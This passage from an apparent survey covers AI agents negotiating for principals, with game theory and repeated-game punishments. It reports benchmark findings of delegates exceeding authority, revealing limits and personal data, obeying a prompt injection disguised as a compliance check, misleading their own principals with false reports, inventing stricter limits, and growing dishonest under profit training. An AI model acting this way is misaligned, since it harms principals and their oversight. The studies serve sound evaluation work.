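Even where a safe improvement exists, insisting on certainty that neither principal ends up worse off can lower their average payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates might reach payoffs of 4 and 0 half the time and 0 and 4 the other half, for an average of 2 each. Both principals could instead get 3 for certain, but no safe improvement allows this, because whichever principal would have got 4 must still get at least 4. Two principals who trust the fifty-fifty estimate should agree on 3 each.

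### Agreeing on the improvement and on the default

A game can have several safe improvements, and the principals may prefer different ones. Suppose the two countries in the desert could replace the war either with the harmless outcome, worth 1 to each, or with a peaceful annexation by the first country, worth 2 to the first and 0 to the second. Both countries prefer either outcome to the −3 they get from war, but they have to agree on which one to use. If they can't, they are back in the original game and might go to war.

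Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty but argue that a principal can benefit without solving it, by accepting whichever improvement the other side asks for, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. The second country would then get 0 instead of −3 in cases that would have led to war, and the same as before in all other cases. If both principals were equally accommodating, they would need a rule for choosing an improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a smaller problem. In a symmetric game, the symmetric improvement is a natural choice.

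Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured this problem in their random games. They treated the choice of improvement as a bargaining problem whose disagreement point is the original game, then checked how often the two parties preferred different improvements and how much of its possible gain each party would keep under the other's favourite. Altering the delegates' payoffs tended to produce easier bargaining problems than the other methods did. Payments generally made the bargaining harder because they let the parties shift gains from one to the other. The methods that find the most improvements can therefore also leave the parties with the most to bargain over.

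The principals may also disagree, or pretend to disagree, about how the original game would have gone. In chicken, each driver has a reason to claim that they would have dared while the other swerved, and to demand compensation for giving that up. Sauerberg and Oesterheld reply that the drivers don't need to agree on what would have happened, because a safe improvement makes the new game at least as good for each of them under every prediction. Each driver can keep their own prediction, sincere or not, and still prefer the new game.

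This reply does not cover a principal that changes its delegate. Once a clash over the desert has become harmless, a country gains by appointing a delegate that always demands. If both countries do so, each gets a payoff of 1 every time, but if the new instructions then fail to take effect, the same two delegates are certain to go to war. This risk is smaller in token games. In the seaway example, the countries' true payoffs keep the old structure, so a more aggressive delegate is a good choice in the token game only if it would have been one in the original.

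The change may even affect payoffs that nobody intended to alter. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that in the usual story about the game of chicken, the winner's reward is that friends admire him for taking a grave risk. If the friends know that the drivers have arranged never to crash, they have no risk to admire, and the winner gets less than before.

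## Limits set by the principal, and whether AI agents keep them

In the desert example, conditional instructions protect both countries only if each delegate follows them exactly. Delegates built on language models sometimes ignore their instructions, misread them or reveal them to the other side. A principal therefore needs to know which instructions to give and how far to rely on them.

A mandate can contain four kinds of instruction:

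- A *price limit* is the worst price the delegate may accept. It usually equals the principal's reservation value, but the principal can choose a stricter one.
- *Authority to bind* covers the steps that the delegate may take without approval and that commit the principal.
- *Disclosure rules* state which facts the delegate may reveal.
- *Rules for asking* state when the delegate must check with the principal first.

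Suppose Celine's bicycle is worth $90 to Rowan, who lets the delegate accept any price up to $60 on its own. Between $60 and $90 it must ask Rowan, and above $90 it must walk away. It is not allowed to mention that Rowan has no other way to get to work. A delegate that agrees to $75 without asking has kept to the price limit but exceeded its authority. If it announces that Rowan would pay up to $90, it has probably cost Rowan money without breaking the price limit or exceeding its authority.

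*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests language models with mandates of this kind. It uses five duties from American agency law, which governs people who act for others. An agent must be loyal, stay within its authority, keep its principal's confidences, deal candidly and work diligently, and it can violate all five duties even if it closes every deal.

### Why less authority can mean a better price

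In a 1956 essay on bargaining, Schelling argued that a negotiator who cannot concede may do better than one who can. A delegate with narrow authority is in this position, because it can truthfully answer every request for more money by saying it has no power to agree.

If both delegates in the bicycle example can agree to any price, they split the $50 of gains equally and settle on $65. Suppose instead that Rowan authorises a price of at most $50 and can't be reached until the talks are over, and that Celine's delegate can verify both facts. Celine's delegate must then choose between selling for $50 and not selling. It sells, because $50 is $10 more than the bicycle is worth to Celine, and Rowan's gain rises from $25 to $40.

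This fails if Celine's delegate doesn't believe the limit is real, or believes that Rowan would raise it when asked. If Rowan's delegate can call Rowan at any time, Celine's delegate will bargain for whatever Rowan would approve. Rules about when a delegate consults its principal protect the principal from its own delegate, but they can therefore also weaken the principal's bargaining position. Celine can set a limit too. If her delegate has no authority to sell for less than $80 and Rowan's limit is lower than that, the two can't trade, although any price between $40 and $90 would benefit both principals.

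Even when only one side commits, it can set the limit wrongly. Suppose Rowan knows only that the bicycle is worth between $30 and $70 to Celine, with every value equally likely. Rowan's delegate offers its limit L and can't go higher, so Celine sells if the bicycle is worth less than L to her. For limits in this range, Rowan's average gain is

(90 − L) × (L − 30) / 40.

| Limit | Chance of a sale | Rowan's gain from a sale | Rowan's average gain |
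|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 25% | $50 | $12.50 |
| $50 | 50% | $40 | $20.00 |
| $60 | 75% | $30 | $22.50 |
| $70 | 100% | $20 | $20.00 |

If the delegates had no limit and always split the gains equally, Rowan would average $20. The best limit, $60, raises this by only $2.50, prevents one sale in four, and lowers Celine's average gain from $20 to $11.25. A limit of $40 leaves Rowan $7.50 worse off than no limit, and Rowan would have to know the range of Celine's values quite well to avoid such a mistake.

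### Telling a delegate the truth

A principal can get a similar effect by misleading its own delegate. Suppose each principal reports a value to its delegate, and the delegates trade at the midpoint of the two reports whenever the buyer's is higher. If Rowan, the buyer, reports $90 and Celine, the seller, reports $40, the price is $65. If Rowan reports $70 instead, the price drops to $55. Celine has the same reason to overstate her value.

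Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this game in 1983. Suppose each principal knows only that the other's value is somewhere between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. In one equilibrium, a seller with value v reports 2v/3 + 25, so sellers' reports are spread evenly from $25 to about $92. A buyer who raises a report b by a dollar gains some extra sales, each worth v − b. But the price also rises by 50 cents in every sale the buyer would have made anyway, which covers all sellers who report between $25 and b. The buyer's best report balances the two effects:

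v − b = (b − 25) / 2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 8.33.

Rowan therefore reports $68.33, Celine reports $51.67, and they trade at $60. If the bicycle were worth $70 to Celine, she would report $71.67 and they would not trade, even though a sale would create $20 of gains. In this equilibrium, the parties trade only when the buyer's true value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and on average they lose about 16% of the possible gains.

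A principal does best to report its value honestly when the report decides only whether it trades, not at what price. If a shop has a fixed price and the delegate buys whenever the reported value is higher, overstating the value can lead to purchases at a loss, and understating it can miss good ones. But a fixed price leaves the delegate nothing to negotiate. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that, when two parties have private values, no set of rules can in general guarantee every beneficial trade if both take part voluntarily and neither has a reason to misreport.

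Principals can also misreport their cost of delay when they write an agent's prompt. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer with private knowledge of demand bargains with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The study ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each model's prompt included a discount factor, a number that determines how quickly a deal loses value as the talks drag on. A firm's real cost of delay is fixed, but the firm can write any discount factor into the prompt. The experiment's design could explain part of the variation in how the parties split the gains, and the discount factors accounted for 90% of that part. The best discount factor for a firm to write depended on its role and its model.

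This seems to conflict with what Anthropic found in Project Deal, its office market. Some participants wanted their agents to be friendly, and others told them to haggle hard and start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. The results may differ because both sides knew the discount factors in the supply-chain study, whereas an instruction to haggle hard was private. That would fit Schelling's argument that a commitment works only if the other side knows about it. But the two experiments also differ in many other ways.

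### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

A principal can write "never pay more than $90" into the delegate's prompt. The model reads this instruction along with the rest of the conversation, including the counterparty's arguments, and whether it obeys depends on the model. Alternatively, an ordinary program outside the model can compare each price with the limit and block any purchase above it, regardless of what the seller argues. Cognizant's arbiter checks bids against a private spending limit in this way.

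Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, measures how often models break a limit that is stated only in the prompt. It covers 252 situations, such as refund requests, medical bills and private sales. The model plays each situation against seven tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios of at most ten turns each. The counterparty is a program with fixed rules. It opens with a poor offer, concedes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance each time, and improves its best offer if the model supplies the right evidence or escalates the complaint. A simulated principal answers the model's questions. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit at the third turn. In 10% of the scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, so the model should walk away.

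Liu tested 17 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 1,435 of these scenarios. The supply-chain study also counted contracts on which one of the parties lost money.

| Study | Models | Breach counted | Share of negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Deal worse than the principal's limit | 26% |
| Liu | Qwen3.5-2B | Deal worse than the principal's limit | 13% |
| Liu | 15 other models from the Gemma, Qwen, GLM, gpt-oss, Granite, Nemotron and OLMo families | Deal worse than the principal's limit | 1–6% |
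| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Baseline models of three companies | Contract at a loss for one party | 19.2% |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Mid-tier models | Contract at a loss for one party | 0.6% |
| *When LLM Agents Negotiate* | Flagship models | Contract at a loss for one party | 0.0% |

Liu's two worst models are also two of the smallest, although size was not a statistically significant predictor within the Gemma and Qwen families. The prompts in the supply-chain study included the formulas for each party's profit, so an agent that accepted a loss had the information it needed to avoid one. (According to the same study, Zhu and colleagues had already warned in 2025 of losses when agents bargain for consumers. Their paper is called *The Automated but Risky Game*.)

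Most models kept to the price limit better than to the rest of the mandate. In 2–23% of negotiations, they accepted a deal without the approval they needed or shared a document they should have asked about first. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. Across all 17 models, 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach of the price limit, authority or confidentiality.

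Liu calls a negotiation a faithful success if it has the right outcome and no breach of this kind. The models' rates of faithful success ranged from 6% to 75%. A careful program with hand-written rules reached 92% using only information the models also had, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the benchmark generates its scenarios. Larger commercial models might do better. Liu tested only models with up to about 120 billion parameters and ran them with little or no step-by-step reasoning.

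Liu also tested remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A code check on binding steps prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not significantly raise the rate of faithful success because the model still gave away confidential information. A checklist of duties in the prompt made no significant difference either. Instructions from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

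Code can check a price by comparing two numbers, but checking for confidential information requires interpreting the delegate's messages. In one of Liu's tactics, the counterparty's messages contain an instruction disguised as an automated compliance check. Gemma-4-12B responded to one such instruction by sending its principal's passport number and home address. Depending on the model, delegates obeyed these instructions in 5–57% of the negotiations that contained one.

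### What it costs to reveal a limit

In 16 of Liu's 17 models, the delegate revealed its principal's limit more often than it broke that limit. Disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80%. One delegate asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145. The provider paid exactly $145.

The counterparty in the benchmark follows fixed rules, so Liu could measure how much stating the limit worsens a delegate's result. On a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful delegate can reach, the careful program averaged 0.70, but it averaged 0 when one added sentence stated its limit. Liu then added the same kind of sentence to the first messages of two language models. The sentence lowered the result by about 0.3 in negotiations that ended in an acceptable deal both with and without it, and where the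 model had not already revealed the limit on its own.

Announcing a limit helps Schelling's negotiator but hurts Liu's delegates because they announce different limits. If Rowan's delegate announces and can prove that it has no authority to pay more than $50, it pays $50. If it instead announces that the bicycle is worth $90 to Rowan, a shrewd seller asks for $90. A principal who wants to use Schelling's method should announce a limit stricter than its reservation value, make that limit binding, and keep the reservation value secret.

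Liu's counterparty always exploits what it learns, but many language models don't. In Project Deal, Rowan's delegate told everyone that it had $100 to spend but still bought the bicycle for $65. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this more systematically by having five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) trade everyday goods such as rice and soap, with the same model on both sides. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played 320 negotiations, 80 in each of four conditions: both sides knew both limits, neither side knew the other's, only the buyer knew both, or only the seller did.

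In the experiment, buyers that didn't know the seller's limit got 58–70% of the gains from sellers that knew both limits, and sellers that didn't know the buyer's limit got 62–68% from buyers that knew both. Game theory predicts the opposite, that a party that knows both limits will take most of the gains. The uninformed side tended to open with an extreme price, and the informed side then moved towards it.

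The informed agents did try to use their advantage. Another language model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information without lying. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents scored as slightly too trusting on a similar scale, but the misleading claims still didn't earn the informed agents a better price.

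Training can remove this protection. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its profit as a seller that knew both limits, against a buyer they left unchanged. One training method raised the average price by 35% of the gains to be divided, and another by 47%. The second method pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. The trained seller's honesty score also fell by up to 0.72, although the training didn't directly reward dishonesty. A limit in the prompt may therefore hold against ordinary counterparties but fail against one trained for profit. A code check on the price would have blocked every purchase above the buyer's limit.

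### Asking the principal

A principal who must approve a deal before the delegate commits to it can catch a bad one. But the principal usually hears about the negotiation only from the delegate. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when principals take part. It uses seven negotiation games, including sales, the division of money and a service contract, and eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

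In half of the 11,200 runs, both delegates received written descriptions of their principals' preferences and then negotiated alone. In the other half, one delegate had to ask its principal about its preferences instead. Another language model played this principal. It advised the delegate before and during the talks and had to approve the final deal, but it couldn't see the messages between the two delegates.

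Delegates with a principal present earned 13.7% more on average. They made more extreme opening offers in some games and generally conceded in smaller steps. The advantage disappeared when the principal answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". When the principal gave advice only before the talks, delegates earned 7.0% more, about half the full advantage. In two games where the parties divide several kinds of goods, the principal's presence made no significant difference. Success in those games also depends on finding trades that benefit both sides, and firmness alone doesn't help with that.

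Having a principal also made some behaviour worse. In 14.3% of runs, the delegate misled its own principal or pressed it without justification, mostly by giving false or incomplete reports about the talks. In one sale, a delegate urged its principal to accept, claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The rate of such behaviour towards the principal ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Inaccurate or otherwise improper behaviour towards the counterparty rose from 2.6% of runs to 5.5%. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of this increase.

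Delegates with passive principals misled or pressed them in 8.6% of runs, so this behaviour doesn't require a demanding principal. One such delegate promised to make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's offer instead, and then blamed "the system". Delegates that did this earned no more than the others, and a principal who looks only at the final price would not notice it.

Some delegates also turned their principals' wishes into fixed limits. One principal called its price a strong target and told its delegate not to invent a stricter limit, but the delegate then told the counterparty that the target was non-negotiable. Delegates made such claims in 17.4% of runs with a principal present and 2.9% without one. The claims resemble Schelling's tactic, but nothing prevented these delegates from conceding. Pan and colleagues found only a very weak link between the claims and higher earnings.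 To benefit from a firm limit, a principal probably has to impose one that the other side can verify.

The principals in this study were simulated and had exact preferences. Real people might be vaguer about what they want, or more suspicious of what their delegates tell them. A principal who can read the full transcript, or who receives the counterparty's offer directly from the trading system, doesn't have to rely on the delegate's account.

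### What the delegate knows about its principal

In most of these experiments, the delegate either starts with its principal's exact limit or can ask for it. Real principals often haven't worked out what something is worth to them, and a delegate that misjudges this can keep its mandate and still make a bad deal. Suppose the bicycle is worth $70 to Rowan, but the delegate estimates from the interview that it is worth $90. The delegate buys it for $85, calculates a gain of $5, and leaves Rowan $15 worse off than with no deal. A code check doesn't catch the error, because it compares the price with the same wrong estimate.

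Anthropic measured this kind of error in Project Swap, the sequel about trading books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Each then sent an agent to trade with the others' agents. The participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could compare their rankings with their agents'. Agent and participant agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, or for about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 22 or 23 for random guesses. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

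But it is a weak basis for a floor. Suppose a participant tells an agent never to swap a book for one the participant would like less. If every pair of books were equally likely to come up, 39% of the swaps that the agent considered improvements would break this rule. The harm may be less serious than the percentage implies, because an agent probably makes most of its mistakes with books that its principal likes about equally.

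According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about the participants. One agent, for example, bought a man a snowboard he already owned. It had correctly inferred that he liked that kind of snowboard, but not that he had no use for a second one.

Better bargaining can't make up for such gaps, and a stricter price limit only reduces what the principal can lose on each purchase. A longer interview addresses the problem more directly. So does requiring the delegate to ask the principal about offers across a wide range of prices, as long as the delegate describes each offer accurately. Both take some of the time the principal hoped to save by delegating.

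### Trades with real goods and money

Nearly all measured breach rates come from simulations, in which nobody receives the goods or pays for them. In Project Deal, by contrast, the employees exchanged the goods after their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% told Anthropic they would pay for such a service.

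The market was run four times, but participants exchanged goods based on only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The comparison between the two models comes from these two runs, so it involves real people's belongings and wishes but no completed sales.

Participants with Opus made about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold the folding bicycle to Rowan for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. The participants hardly noticed such differences. On average, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results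 with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, but if people elsewhere are equally unlikely to notice, they can't be relied on to replace a weak delegate.

In the supply-chain study, the stronger model didn't always get the better deal. Among one company's models, the more capable one took a larger share of the gains, but this pattern didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27% of the gains as a seller against other companies' flagships. A principal choosing a delegate would have to test it in the role it will play and against the models it is likely to meet.

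People have found weaknesses in AI agents that a scripted opponent might miss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. When Anthropic tried again with newer models and revised instructions, it recounted that employees had goaded the original agent into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom talked another AI agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The people in both cases were trying to see what they could get away with, so the losses show that a delegate may need protection from people who are merely curious, but not how often ordinary customers would cause such losses.

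The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* reports a more cautious arrangement, in which agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated the price of a US Treasury security. Microsoft's treasury department described the boundaries of a satisfactory deal to its agent. BNY's software controlled which agents could take part and what they could do, and let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way. Humans then approved the trade, which the two companies billed as the first of its kind. One supervised trade is not enough evidence to estimate how often the agents would have broken their limits without the software and the approval.

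## Punishing broken agreements in repeated dealings

In a single round of the capacity example, a delegate that Cheats a partner who Honours gains 2 for its principal, and the partner can do nothing about it. If the firms share machines every day, the partner can respond the next day. This may keep both delegates to the agreement if they care enough about the next day and expect a response.

### How much patience an agreement needs

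Let a payoff in the next round be worth d times the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away d² times. The *discount factor* d is between 0 and 1 and can reflect impatience or the chance that the dealings will end. If every round has a 20% chance of being the last and the principals don't otherwise mind waiting, d is 0.8.

Two delegates that always Honour each earn 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which equals 3/(1 − d). Suppose each will Honour until somebody Cheats and then Cheat forever, a strategy that game theorists call *grim trigger*. The first to Cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Honouring is at least as good if

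3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or d ≥ 1/2. If the partner instead Blocks forever, the offender gets 5 once and then at most 0. The condition becomes 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5, or d ≥ 2/5, so the harsher punishment also deters somewhat less patient delegates.

The *folk theorem* generalises this reasoning. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) explains that the theorem got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. It applies to any average payoffs that the parties can produce by following some schedule of moves and that give each party more than its punishment value. For any such payoffs, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium that produces them if d is close enough to 1. In this equilibrium, the parties follow the schedule, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that party to its punishment value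 from then on. A departure brings a limited, one-time gain and a continuing loss, which outweighs the gain if the party is patient enough.

The theorem covers bad agreements as well as good ones. Suppose the first firm Cheats in nine rounds out of ten while the second Honours, and both Honour in the tenth. The average payoffs are 4.8 and 0.3. At d = 0.95, the second firm prefers this to being Blocked forever. Cheating in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the delegates are. A principal therefore can't treat 3 as its floor just because the dealings repeat. Under the theorem, it can count only on a payoff above its punishment value, which is 0.

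The dealings must also have no known end. If both delegates know that round 100 is the last, both will Cheat in it because nobody can respond afterwards. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they Cheat in round 99 too, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. (This assumes that they can reason that far. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, mention older results in which players with limited computing resources can cooperate in equilibrium even when the game has a fixed length.)

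### Punishments that the punisher would carry out

A delegate that Blocks forever gets −1 in every round, although it could get at least 0 by Cheating. Once the partner has Cheated, punishment cannot undo the harm, and the punisher would be better off stopping. A partner who foresees this has no reason to fear the threat. The basic version of the folk theorem relies on threats of this kind, as Halpern and colleagues point out, because a Nash equilibrium does not require that the parties would want to carry out their threats after a deviation.

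A stricter standard, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, requires that nobody could gain by changing strategy after any history, including histories that would never occur if everyone kept to the plan. Unlike permanent Blocking, grim trigger meets this standard, because once both delegates expect Cheat forever, neither gains by doing anything else.

Blocking can still be a credible punishment if it is short and leads back to cooperation. Suppose the delegates follow these rules:

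1. Both Honour as long as nobody deviates.
2. After a deviation, both Block for one round and then return to Honour.
3. If either of them fails to Block in that round, the punishment starts again.

A delegate that Cheats gains 2 today (5 instead of 3) and loses 4 tomorrow (−1 instead of 3). It is better off Honouring if 4d ≥ 2, or d ≥ 1/2. A delegate that skips the punishment gains 1 today (0 instead of −1), but the punishment then starts again and costs it 4 tomorrow. It is better off Blocking if 4d ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1/4. Both conditions hold whenever d is at least 1/2. (Checking single departures is enough here, because if none of them pays, no series of departures pays either.)

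The offender takes part in its own punishment because that is the quickest way to return to earning 3 a round. Punishing for one round and then forgiving deters exactly the same delegates as Cheating forever.

Delegates with d between 2/5 and 1/2 need a harsher punishment. Two rounds of Blocking would deter many of them from Cheating, but they would not carry it out, because at the start of the punishment two rounds at −1 would outweigh the later cooperation. A shared coin solves this. The delegates toss it after each round in which both Block, then return to Honour on heads and Block again on tails. At d = 2/5, the prospect of returning to Honour exactly offsets the Blocking, so the whole punishment is worth 0. No punishment can be more severe, since nobody can hold a delegate below 0, and this is the severity that permanent Blocking only appeared to achieve.

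The economist Dilip Abreu showed in 1988 that this approach works generally. The worst credible punishment for each party is enough to determine what a group can sustain. The others can use that punishment after any deviation by the party, however small, and restart it if the party resists. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin had proved in 1986 that the folk theorem still holds when punishments must be credible. For two parties, their punishment resembles the one above, in which each holds down the other's payoff for a limited time before both return to the agreement. For three or more, their method rewards the punishers afterwards, which is possible only if the parties' payoffs can vary separately.

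### Why not forgive?

After one delegate Cheats, both are due to Block as punishment. Before they do, either can propose that they skip the punishment and Honour today instead. Both should accept, since each would get 3 rather than −1. But a delegate that expects this loses nothing by Cheating. The problem is worse for software delegates than for people because software can renegotiate in seconds.

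One remedy is a punishment that the victim would not want to cancel. For example, the offender must Honour for one round while the victim Cheats, after which both Honour again. The victim gets 5 in that round and has no reason to settle for 3. The offender gained 2 by Cheating and loses 3 in the punishment round, so the punishment deters delegates with d of at least 2/3. The offender accepts the punishment if 3d ≥ 1, because by refusing it would gain 1 now but lose another 3 in the next round. The agreement now survives renegotiation, but the delegates must be more patient than before.

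Economists call an equilibrium *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never jointly want to leave it for another equilibrium under consideration. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, object that this approach leaves out what happens when the parties fail to agree. Negotiators often harm each other during a dispute, as when workers strike or a firm locks them out. Side payments cause a further difficulty, because the two firms together get 5 instead of 6 while the victim Cheats and the offender Honours, so they could still gain by cancelling the punishment and sharing the extra 1.

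In Miller and Watson's model, each round begins with talks in which the parties can pay each other. If the talks fail, neither pays, and both follow a plan for that round that may be wasteful. If the talks succeed, the parties choose the best plan available and split the gain from agreeing according to their bargaining power. The result is called a *contractual equilibrium*. The parties always renegotiate, but a party that has misbehaved faces a worse outcome if the talks fail.

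In the capacity example with d = 0.8, an unbroken agreement is worth 15 to each firm. Suppose the second firm has Cheated and the two have equal bargaining power. If today's talks fail, the second firm must Honour while the first Cheats, and they talk again tomorrow. Counting all later rounds, this path is worth 22 to the first firm and 7 to the second. If both return to Honour at once, the total is 30, which is 1 more than if talks fail. They split that gain equally and end up with 22.5 and 7.5. The second firm therefore pays the first 7.5, and they resume cooperation immediately. If today's talks fail, the second firm still has a reason to Honour, because doing so reduces tomorrow's payment from 7.5 to 6.25.

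In general, the payment is 1.5/(1 − d), which deters Cheating if d is at least 4/7. Forgiveness no longer undermines the agreement, because the offender has to pay for it. Miller and Watson prove that for any finite two-party game of this kind and any discount factor, a contractual equilibrium exists and all such equilibria give the parties the same total payoff. That total can depend heavily on who has the bargaining power.

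### False alarms

So far each delegate has known exactly what its partner did. In practice, a network fault may keep promised machines from appearing, and the partner may conclude that somebody Cheated.

Suppose a shared monitor reports a breach in one round out of ten when both delegates have Honoured. Under grim trigger, cooperation lasts ten rounds on average, after which both firms get 1 a round forever. If the delegates instead Block for one round after each report, they Block in one round out of eleven on average, and each firm averages 2.64 a round in the long run. Even with this milder punishment, the delegates must be a little more patient than they would without errors, with d of at least 0.59 instead of 0.5, because a delegate that Honours still faces a 10% risk of punishment and so gains less by Honouring.

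The delegates must carry out the punishment even if both suspect a false alarm. If they excuse every breach that might have been a network fault, a delegate can Cheat and blame it on the network.

The effect of a warning signal also depends on who sees it. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) studies a claimant who takes a share of a resource and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of how much. The responder can accept the claim or start a conflict that leaves both with nothing. When they meet only once, every equilibrium involves some conflict, even though each knows what the other wants, because a claimant whose every claim was accepted would take more than the resource was worth.

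When the claimant and the responder meet repeatedly and both see the signal of how much the claimant took, they can agree on a threshold. The claimant takes a moderate share, and the responder fights whenever the signal crosses the threshold. The responder would gain by accepting instead, but the claimant would notice, and permanent conflict would follow with some probability. If only the responder sees the signal, the claimant can't tell whether the responder has accepted when it should have fought. The responder then prefers to accept as long as it gets anything at all, so its threat to fight isn't credible. Wolitzky shows that under a large class of strategies the claimant then takes everything. Two firms that share machines should therefore keep a usage log that both can read, even if one of them already has accurate records.

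### Computing a punishment

A delegate must know how to impose the punishment value before it can threaten its partner with it. With two parties this is easy, because the linear program for security strategies also yields the most damaging attack. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, build a complete equilibrium this way for any two parties that care about their long-run average payoffs. "Polynomial-time" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. Repetition makes the problem easier for two parties, since nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium of a single round.

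Parties who deal repeatedly seldom face the same table of payoffs each time. A firm that wears out its machines today, for example, has fewer to share tomorrow. In a *stochastic game*, the parties' moves affect the situation in which they move next, and a table of every possible plan could be infinitely large. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, by Munoz de Cote and Littman, presents an algorithm that doesn't need this table. The algorithm first computes, to any desired accuracy, what each party can secure alone and the attack that holds it to that amount. It then looks for the outcome that maximises the smaller of the two parties' gains over these amounts. It does this by treating the parties as one player who maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs, and adjusting the weights until the gains balance. Each step at least halves the area left to search.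 The parties then play for this outcome and keep the attacks as threats. In the capacity example, this gives each firm 3.

With three or more parties, even the punishment value is hard to compute when the punishers randomise separately. Borgs and colleagues prove this with a game based on colouring a network. Two punishers each name a node and give it one of three colours. The third party wins if it guesses a node that either of them named, if they gave the same node different colours, or if they gave neighbouring nodes the same colour. If the network can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, the punishers can both use that colouring and hold the third party to a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of nodes. If no such colouring exists, they can't keep the chance that low. Deciding whether a network has such a colouring is NP-hard, so computing the punishment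 value, even approximately, is NP-hard too.

Borgs and colleagues show that a group cannot, in general, avoid the problem by looking for an equilibrium that doesn't use the punishment value. Finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three parties is at least as hard as finding one of a single-round game with two, which computer scientists believe to be intractable.

Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but dispute the conclusion. They argue that if finding an equilibrium is too hard for any practical program, we should also assume that the parties are practical programs, with limited time and memory. Such parties can't break good encryption. When one of them deviates, the others use their moves in the game to exchange encrypted messages and agree on a secret random seed. They then use the seed to coordinate their punishment, as the two rivals used a shared coin when they attacked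 the firm's morning or evening job. They can compute this punishment with a linear program. The offender sees every move but can't predict the punishment. The result is an approximate equilibrium that a program can find in polynomial time. To make the punishment credible, Halpern and colleagues also limit its length and change the encryption keys often.

The construction needs no private channel because the players send messages through their moves. Delegates that can write to each other privately could share a seed more simply. The hardness result is therefore a smaller obstacle for software than it first appears, if the punishers can coordinate and the payoff table is correct.

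### Whether AI agents retaliate

Programs have retaliated for decades, mostly because their designers programmed them to. The best-known rule is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made it famous around 1980. In 2017 Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich extended the idea to simple video games, where no single move amounts to cheating. Their agents learned one cooperative and one selfish way of playing. Following a rule the designers wrote, each agent tracked how much its partner had gained by not cooperating and switched to selfish play for long enough to cancel the gain.

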